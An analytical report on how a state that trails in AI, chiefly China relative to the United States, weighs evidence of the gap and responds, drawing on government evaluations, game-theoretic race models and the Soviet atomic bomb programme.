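# How a Trailing State Responds to Confirmed AI Inferiority

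## What does it mean for a state to be shown to be behind in AI?

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as part of national power and compare their best systems with those of their rivals. The state with the most capable systems is the leader. A trailing state is one whose best systems are less capable than a rival's, and the gap is how far behind they are, measured in months or test scores. Nearly every state trails another, usually with only a vague idea of how far behind it is. Inferiority is confirmed only when the state itself accepts that it is behind, based on evidence it trusts, and can no longer dismiss the ranking as rumour or a rival's boasting. The main present case is China trailing the United States, though the United States would face the same choices if it found itself behind.

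In the simplest case, a state is shown to be behind in AI when its best model scores clearly lower than a rival's on the same tests. Something close to this happened in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, ran nine benchmarks (scored sets of tasks) on several American models and on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent to DeepSeek's 44 on rewriting software tools in a new programming language, and 71 to 32 on hacking exercises. The two scored nearly the same in competition mathematics. CAISI (2026) then combined the results on one scale, where GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher. By CAISI's own conversion, that means roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier by about eight months, while the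 tests DeepSeek had chosen to publish implied a gap of about two months. An official in Beijing who has both estimates has to decide which to believe before deciding what to do.

Broadly, a trailing state can do four things. It can launch a crash programme, a state-directed effort to catch up fast by taking money, people and priority from other uses. It can steal or copy the leader's work. It can accept its position, and perhaps side with the leader in return for access or protection. Or it can threaten the leader's projects with sabotage, or in the extreme case military attack, to slow or stop them. A state can easily combine most of these. For example, it might copy current models while it builds a chip industry for future ones, and issue threats to buy time for both. Siding with the leader is harder to combine with the others, since it is hard to ask the leader to share its technology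 while stealing it.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given moment, and models lose that status quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world on one comparison site in July 2026 to ninth by September because other developers had released newer models.

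To train such a model, a developer adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, while most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI can therefore run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and test it as much as it likes. If an American model's weights are private, a Chinese evaluator can at best send it questions through its maker's interface, and cannot test it at all before its release.

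Training and running models both take computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. The best chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Distillation lets a developer avoid some of the need for compute. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes it as sending prompts to one model and training another on the responses, with the prompts chosen to target the skills the developer wants. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Washington objects to Chinese firms distilling American models without permission.

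Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, and superintelligence means one that far outperforms the best people at nearly all of it. Neither has an agreed test, so a leading state could announce AGI and its rival could reasonably deny it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. If the first state to build superintelligence gets one, an eight-month delay is a catastrophe for every other state, but it is only an inconvenience if AI spreads through economies more as electricity did. President Trump seems to hold the first view. The Korea Times quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins."

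In international relations, balancing means building up one's own strength or alliances against a stronger or threatening state, and bandwagoning means siding with that state. A crash programme is a form of balancing.

### What could convince a government

Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence to obtain and to dismiss. Developers prepare for the tests and choose which results to publish. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a Chinese model of August 2026, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, so a high score may overstate a model's ability. A developer's own results are more convincing when they show its model behind. Moonshot published comparisons on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude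 Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot had every reason to choose favorable tests, so Beijing should find this result harder to dismiss than anything an American agency publishes.

Evaluations by a rival government tend to be more rigorous but less likely to persuade the trailing state. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it had any results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's self-reported scores to check that it was running the model properly, and included two tests with unpublished questions, which DeepSeek could hardly have trained on. But the trailing state cannot inspect those tests either. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls against China, and it headlined its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models with the words "Shortcomings and Risks", so a suspicious reader would see its work as advocacy.

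Some test results also go unpublished. A former American AI diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in 2025, and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the department that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its findings on Chinese models. A rival may well assume that the unpublished results are the ones that would have weakened the case that it is behind.

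Joint testing would remove some of these doubts if the trailing state took part. The nearest example involved two allies. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI together tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a second test, with 41 flaws in a browser engine to exploit, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

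The two institutes call these results preliminary and add that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A general could fairly object that the tests leave out much of what makes a real network hard to attack and do not cover targeting, logistics or weapons. If Chinese testers took part, the leader would be least willing to show them its unreleased models, which determine how far ahead it is.

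A state believes its own spies more readily than a rival's press release. Stolen weights would be the best proof, because the state could compare the leader's model with its own on tests it designed itself. Short of that, spies tend to see one company at one moment, and a stolen document may be a plant. Companies in the trailing state can also learn about a rival's model by querying it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, which it attributes to Alibaba. If the attribution is right, Alibaba's engineers probably don't need CAISI's evaluations to know how good Claude is at writing software.

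The remaining kind of proof is an event that everybody sees, such as a cyberattack or a startling product. Such events persuade politicians who never read an evaluation, but can also mislead them. When R1 came out in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day and many Americans concluded that China had caught up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says they were at most half right, because almost two years later the best Chinese models are still about six months behind. A leader's showpiece can mislead a trailing state in the same way, since outsiders see the success but not the failures or the cost behind it.

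### How far behind China is

China is behind on every published measure, including those in Chinese state media, but the measures differ on how far. The longest series comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index. Government evaluations include CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability.

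Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, expresses the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) gives its June figure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives its latest figure and quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) includes an estimate from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The newest estimate, and the bleakest for Beijing, is in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported in late November that the gap might reach nine months.

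| Who gives the figure | What it compares | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | 2023 to late 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | about 8 months | April 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models of equal score | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months | mid-2026 |
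| Sacks, in Axios | US lead over China | 6 to 9 months | June 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top Chinese and US models | about 3% | October 2026 |
| Zhang, in China Daily | Large Chinese and US models | 2 to 3 months | October 2026 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | up to 9 months | November 2026 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in December 2025, 6 percent below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was two weeks older. Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached about 144 in March, so DeepSeek was also eight months behind. The percentage is small because the index moves slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen only 14 points a year since September 2024. The same caution applies to the 2.7 percent gap that War on the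 Rocks cites from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which comes from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

A gap measured in months is not exact either. Epoch's margin of error for that one DeepSeek score runs from 141 to 147, about as much as the frontier advanced between December 2024 and the middle of 2025. The gap also shows only how long ago the leader was where the trailing state is now. The trailing state may take more or less time to reach the leader's present position.

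The choice of tests explains another part of the difference between estimates. Zhang's estimate of two to three months is close to what DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks implied, while CAISI's estimate of eight months came from a list that included tests DeepSeek had left out. The gap also depends on the subject tested. GLM-5.2 matched an American model six months older overall, but at hacking it matched one only four months older. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, though the two recent open models it names are both Chinese. It found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

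The measured gap narrows with a Chinese release and widens again with the next American one, so a single month's reading can be used to support almost any headline. Comparing release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the lead. The two-month figure is one analyst's guess, but it is hard to dispute that the correction should favor the United States.

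The most defensible estimate for 2026 seems to be that China trails the United States by six to eight months in the general ability of released models, and by somewhat more if unreleased American models are counted. The evidence for a gap of two to three months is weaker. Whether China's leaders believe any of these estimates, and how much they would care, is a separate question.

### Gaps in chips, adoption and military use

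Chinese models trail American ones by some months, but the gap in chips is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The think tank IFP put the American advantage in compute from chips produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The chips also differ in quality. They have to pass data to one another quickly during training, and according to Epoch AI, Huawei's network for this has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

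RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave one reason the models are so close: it is harder for export controls to stop one training run than to hold back a whole industry. A country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them to train a good model, but it may then struggle to serve that model to customers. An analyst for the Council on Foreign Relations saw this difficulty in DeepSeek V4. Copying is another reason the models are close. For a trailing state, the chip gap is probably more worrying than the model gap, because it limits what the state can train and run next year.

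The picture is less one-sided for adoption, meaning how widely firms, offices and households use AI. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, over 30 days to early October 2026. But 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In April 2026, Kyle Chan testified to a House committee about "AI Plus", a national drive to put AI into Chinese factories, hospitals and government services. A JPMorganChase report describes the two countries as making different bets, the US on frontier capability and China on adoption and scale.

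Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks outsiders overestimate China's advantages because they mistake ambitions for achievements. Her clearest example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful compute. She is arguing against the American fear of losing the lead, and hers is the stronger argument on the narrow question of who builds the best model. But a government that cares more about its factories than about having the best model could accept everything she says and still not feel beaten.

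The gap in military use causes the most fear and has the least public evidence. War on the Rocks describes the American military as relying on the country's advantage in frontier models. The Jamestown Foundation found that much of the published research on distilling models without detection comes from people affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither fact shows how large the military gap is. CAISI's benchmarks cannot show it either, because they do not measure how well an army can use its models. An army that puts a six-month-old model into its command posts may be better off than one that has the newest model and no way to use it.

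## Does learning that it is behind make a state race harder or give up?

A government that accepts its best AI systems are seven months behind a rival's has a reason to hurry if it thinks it can catch up, but if it thinks it can't, the same money may do more good elsewhere. Game theorists have modelled this choice for more than a decade, usually as a contest between two states to be first with a technology that is both powerful and dangerous.

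In most of these models, racing harder means taking fewer precautions. Each state starts with a fixed ability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The models therefore address whether a state that knows the size of the gap takes risks it would otherwise avoid, but not whether a trailing state would increase its budget.

### The curse of too much information

The later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

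A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which all capabilities are public. For two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each knows its own, and 42 percent when all are public. They called this "the curse of too much information". In their model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, but public knowledge is not always riskier than private knowledge. With enmity and maximum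 capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge.

A state that gets proof it is behind moves from the second situation to the third, so the comparison between those two matters most here. The model's weakness is its assumption that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a peer-reviewed article, put the luck back in. Two states compete. Each has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, which leaves it with a performance of k = x − s. State i then beats state j with probability

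exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

Economists call this a logistic contest function. The parameter m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning at m = 6 and a 99 percent chance at m = 50.

The payoffs are the same as before, with enmity now written η: 1 for winning safely, 1 − η when the rival wins safely, and 0 for disaster. Each state therefore chooses its safety to maximise

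sᵢ × (chance that i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × (chance that j wins).

Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the game for the same three information cases. When neither state knows any capability, both choose the same safety level, and the race is never riskier than in the private case, where each state knows only its own capability. In the private case, strong states are careful and weak ones are not, because a weak state expects to lose unless it hurries. At very high decisiveness, a state's safety in this case is x/(1 + η), capped at 1.

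When both capabilities are public, each state's choice depends on the gap between them, Δ. At very high decisiveness, the leader's safety is min(1, Δ/η), where η is enmity, and the trailing state's is (1 − η) times the leader's. For example, if the gap is 0.45, enmity is 0.9, and the leader starts with a safety of 0.8, the trailing state can win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.35, because the difference in precautions then outweighs the difference in capability. Winning is worth about 0.35 to it, while losing is worth only 0.08 (a tenth of 0.8). It therefore lowers its safety, and the leader has to lower its own in response.

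The trailing state is no longer tempted to undercut the leader once the leader's safety level falls to 0.5. To win from there, the trailing state would have to go below 0.05, and a win at 0.05 is worth no more to it than the 0.05 it gets from losing. The leader therefore wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

### What changes when the gap becomes known

The table repeats this calculation for three gaps and two levels of enmity. Its last column gives the risk in the private case, before either state learns the gap. In that column, the trailing state's capability is 0.5, so the leader's is 0.59, 0.95 or 1.40.

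| Enmity η | Gap Δ | Leader's safety, gap known | Trailing state's safety, gap known | Disaster risk, gap known | Disaster risk, gap unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 10% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% | 7% |

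A small gap is dangerous once both states know of it, because the trailing state can close it by cutting corners and the leader knows this. No amount of corner-cutting would close a large gap, so the leader can take every precaution. When enmity is lower, the risk reaches zero at a smaller gap, 0.5 in the lower half of the table compared with 0.9 in the upper half.

The trailing state's own behaviour is less reassuring. When enmity is 0.9, its safety is 0.26 before it learns the gap and lower afterwards in all three rows, even when the leader is far ahead. When enmity is 0.5, its safety starts at 0.33, then falls if the gap turns out to be small and rises if it is larger. So in this model, a hostile state that learns it is far behind becomes less careful, but it is harmless because a state that far behind never wins when decisiveness is very high.

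At moderate decisiveness, even a state that is hopelessly behind adds some risk. Setting the derivative of its expected payoff to zero gives the trailing state's best safety level as (1 − η) times the leader's safety, plus 1/(m × the leader's chance of winning). For a state hopelessly behind, with m = 6 and η = 0.9, this is about 0.27, lower than the 0.37 it would choose in a dead heat. At this decisiveness, the three gaps in the upper half of the table give disaster risks of roughly 62, 49 and 17 percent. About three quarters of the 17 percent comes from the chance that the trailing state wins by luck with a technology it has barely made safe.

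Emery-Xu and colleagues write that states compete less when they find themselves far apart. For the trailing state alone, that is true only when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.2, the same formula gives a safety level of about 0.97 for a state that is far behind, which is close to giving up the race.

### When disclosure is the riskier case

The table covers particular gaps. To compare disclosure with secrecy in general, Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the two states might have. In their main figure, which uses a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

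When every state's capability is public, the danger comes from states that are nearly level. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from two weak states that both hurry because they know they are weak. As decisiveness falls, nearly level states slow down quickly because a little extra speed no longer gains them much, while weak states that cannot see their rival behave much as before. Below m = 6, therefore, telling every state where it stands does more good than harm.

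The number 6 is unreliable because it changes with the model's settings. With unlimited decisiveness and the other settings unchanged, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at 49.5 percent with either public or private knowledge, so the added risk from disclosure shrinks to almost nothing. If the maximum capability is 5 instead of 1.44, which lets states differ much more in ability, the formulas give 17 percent with public knowledge and 5 percent with private. These results suggest that disclosure can be the worse case when small leads decide the race, but how much worse depends on quantities nobody has measured for AI.

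Decisiveness is hard to judge for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confidence about the path to a technology as a sign of high decisiveness, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining time well, and the Manhattan Project's spending reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The steady rise of test scores at the AI frontier looks more like the situation in 1942 than in 1939. But it only makes the next model predictable, while the decisiveness parameter, m, concerns winning the whole race, and no one can yet say where an AI race ends.

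### Do the historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical races, sorted by the size of the gap and by what the states knew about it.

| Knowledge of capabilities | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| Public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

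Only the bottom row matters for a state that has proof it is behind. The space race fits in one respect, since the United States sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik showed that it was narrowly behind. But the risk in the model is an accident caused by skimping on precautions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The space race is therefore better evidence that a trailing state hurries than that it becomes reckless.

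The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the closest match to a state that learns it is far behind and gives up. Most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have never tried to catch up. Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build nuclear weapons but decided not to. However, treaty members also receive peaceful nuclear technology, and states that break out of the treaty risk harsh retaliation. The model includes neither the reward nor the threat, and either could explain the restraint on its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues name North Korea as the exception because they think its hostility was strong enough to make it start a weapons program from far behind. That agrees with the model's formula for a hostile state far behind.

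The top row fits less well. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals did not race because they did not know they were behind. That is plausible, but the superpowers were far ahead of South Africa, so it is hard to identify the capable leader with a small lead. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was behind and responded by building large numbers of missiles, which is not the same as building them carelessly.

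The table has one case per cell, and the people who chose the cases already knew the model, so it can illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The American missile build-up rested on a wrong estimate, which does suggest that a state's belief about the gap matters more than the gap itself.

### The frustrated laggard

In the models so far, each state makes a single choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft labeled preliminary, models a race that runs over many periods. A state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. The state also decides each period whether to wait or to deploy either the strongest version of the technology it can build, which is the riskiest, or a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and effective.

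An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing (e is again enmity), and −1 for a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compared a race in which the leader is at level 2 and the trailing state at level 1 with one in which both are at level 2.

The trailing state's only usable technology is one it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally strong at a much lower risk. Whether it waits until then depends on how much it hates to lose and how well its present technology works. Stafford and colleagues multiply the two, using for the second the chance that a level 1 attempt ends the race one way or the other. The product determines which of three situations results:

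- When it is low, nobody deploys anything before reaching level 3, and the risk is zero.
- When it is in the middle, the trailing state waits. Both states deploy early only if they draw level, so a tie is riskier than a gap.
- When it is high, the trailing state gambles on its immature technology, and the gap is riskier than the tie.

In the illustration, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying one step below it carries a 1 percent risk. The first situation then applies up to a product of 0.02, and the third begins somewhere between 0.02 and 0.15.

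Stafford and colleagues compare the trailing state with a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and runners far behind accept defeat. The runners to worry about are slightly behind, because they can win only by cheating. The public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a trailing state that is both hostile and capable as "willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage".

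This complicates the earlier result, in which a wider known gap meant a safer race. The results differ partly because the races end differently. In the one-shot race the more capable state usually wins, so the trailing state's recklessness seldom has consequences. In Stafford and colleagues' race the trailing state can make a risky attempt to win in any period before the leader finishes, and the leader's superior knowledge does not make that attempt less likely to work. They call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial, but the assumption that the leader's knowledge gives it no protection is doubtful for AI, where a leader could presumably use its better systems to defend against worse ones.

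The models also differ in whether waiting has value. In one, a state that has drawn level can hope to reach the safe technology first, so it has a reason to hold back that a trailing state lacks. In the other, a one-shot race, there is nothing to wait for. In both models, a hostile trailing state still takes greater risks than it would in a tie, at least when decisiveness is moderate, but the models differ on whether those risks are likely to hurt anyone.

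These gaps can't be converted into months, because Stafford and colleagues' gap is one step on a scale of three and Emery-Xu and colleagues' gap is a number with no unit. Still, a state whose models are six to eight months behind and in wide use is a capable competitor. If its government also regards losing as close to catastrophe, it belongs with the competitors that are slightly behind and race harder. A much larger gap in chips could eventually move it to the group that gives up.

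Safety research can also change a trailing state's choice, sometimes for the worse. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest technology if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Above that, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing state holds back. A discovery that cuts the risk from 18 percent to 16 percent could therefore bring the trailing state back into the race, which would raise the overall chance of disaster.

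### Pausing, and letting the other side catch up

The idea that laggards give up goes back to the economics of patent races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, list models from the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. This reasoning depends on the runner-up paying for research and winning nothing. A country that finishes second in AI can still use its AI in its factories and army, so this reason to quit is weaker for states than for firms chasing a single patent.

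In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite of the older result. They ask when two states would each prefer to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses has none. The model also includes the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the race, and the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

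In the model's harshest setting, the winner gets everything and a small lead counts for a lot. Two evenly matched states would each keep to a mutual pause if they thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state trails by 0.2, it has a 12 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, and it would prefer to pause only if it thought losing control was at least 3.6 times as bad. The leader would pause at 1.4, even if the other state raced.

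Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader stops and the trailing state races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Racing against a paused leader raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, while racing against a paused rival would raise the leader's chance only from 88 to 97 percent. A state that learns it is behind thus has more to gain from breaking a pause than it thought, and it bears the risk of an accident only if it wins. If losing safely is not a total loss, and the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the trailing state's threshold drops from 3.6 to 2.2.

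Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms in which the gap can change at any time, and they think the model might apply to the United States and China. In the model, danger depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger by racing until it reaches the frontier. In one equilibrium, which they call pacing, the follower races until it catches up, the leader slows down at some point to let it, and the two then advance together no faster than safety research does. In another equilibrium, both race forever.

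When the danger is neither very low nor very high, both equilibria are possible, and which one occurs depends on what the leader expects the follower to do. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead of a follower that will never stop racing. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the follower would instead slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down. The follower races at first in both cases, so its racing does not prove that it intends to keep going.

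Visibility also matters after the two sides have drawn level. If internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, when the danger is intermediate, restraint then survives only if the delay is short. But faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they show that when rivals only partly trust each other, better monitoring can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

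### What the models leave out

A trailing state in these models can hurry, wait or pause. Most real governments have other options, including espionage, which none of the models covers. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it as an extension and note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Spying would change the problem because the same stolen files could show a state how far behind it is and help it catch up.

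In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the trailing state also cannot damage the leader's programme. This omission matters most for large gaps, which are the safest in their model. A state with no chance of winning may still be able to stop its rival from winning, and the wider the gap, the less it loses by wrecking the race. If the model included sabotage, large gaps might well be the most dangerous.

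The model also leaves out alliances. What the loser receives, 1 − η, is fixed, so the leader cannot raise it to make defeat more bearable. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention agreements to share technology with incapable laggards as a possible remedy, but no player in their game can offer one.

In the models, public knowledge also means that both states know the exact gap and each knows that the other knows. A government with conflicting estimates is somewhere between the private and public cases, and might act on whichever estimate its officials prefer. Knowledge about AI is uneven, since the United States can examine Chinese models more closely than China can examine American ones. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more doubt about the gap would make a joint pause easier to sustain.

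Only the models by Stafford and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh let the gap change over time, and neither requires a state to spend resources to make progress. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, capability is fixed before the race begins. They defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its military budget much, though they admit that it cannot explain why most states never started a nuclear weapons programme. In their model, a trailing state that doubled its spending on chips and engineers after learning the gap, while keeping every precaution in place, would not count as racing harder.

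## When does a trailing state launch a crash programme?

Because the race models leave out extra spending, they cannot show when a crash programme is worth its cost. Put crudely, it pays when

p × V × (T − t) > C.

Here p is the chance of success, V is the capability's yearly value to the state, T is how many years it stays valuable, t is how many years the programme takes, and C is the value of whatever the state gives up. A wide gap lowers p and raises t. A four-year programme secures 16 years of value if the capability stays valuable for 20 years, but only one year if the leader is going to win for good in five.

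It also matters whether the programme's goal stays fixed. A few atomic bombs can deter an attacker that has thousands, so a state building its first bomb has a fixed goal. But an AI model that equals today's best one will be out of date in months. A trailing state may therefore do better to spend emergency money on chips, which every later model will also need.

Governments seldom make this calculation explicitly. In the three cases below, their decisions also depended on what proof they had and how easily they could take resources from everyone else.

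### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

Soviet leaders waited almost four years to act in earnest on evidence that they were behind. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on a British report which concluded that an atomic bomb could be built in two to three years with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says Moscow did nothing with the report because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap.

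Stalin approved an atomic research project in September 1942, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. It stayed small during the war, with about twenty physicists, according to the museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were by then well informed about the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but felt no urgency even as the Americans prepared their first test. A KGB officer attributed this lack of urgency to Beria's doubts.

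The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended Soviet doubts about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria at the head of a nine-man Special Committee with its own account at the State Bank. A new directorate took over the project's laboratories and factories, and no outside body could interfere with its work, or ask about it, without special permission. The decree also made Beria responsible for organising foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

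The end of the war freed people and money at about the same time as Hiroshima, so the bombing may not fully explain the Soviet crash programme. But Germany had already surrendered when Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request in May, so proof that the bomb worked seems to have mattered more than spare resources.

Stalin's view of the future also favoured a long programme. Holloway says Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon and thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away. T in the formula was therefore large, so a bomb that arrived in 1950 would still be worth having. In the meantime, Stalin meant to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage by refusing to look frightened.

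In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 the atomic bomb project involved more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 others prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the bomb material.

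The programme needed so many miners because uranium was its worst bottleneck. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that December that the United States controlled some 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But a Soviet search team had already found a hidden store of 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Prospectors then found large deposits in the part of Germany the Soviet army occupied. American control of uranium failed because the ore was in the ground in many places. This offers only a little encouragement to a state short of advanced chips, because chips have to be manufactured.

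According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Soviet espionage gave Beria a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had also told the Soviets about a property of plutonium that they could not measure because they had no samples. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, copied the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

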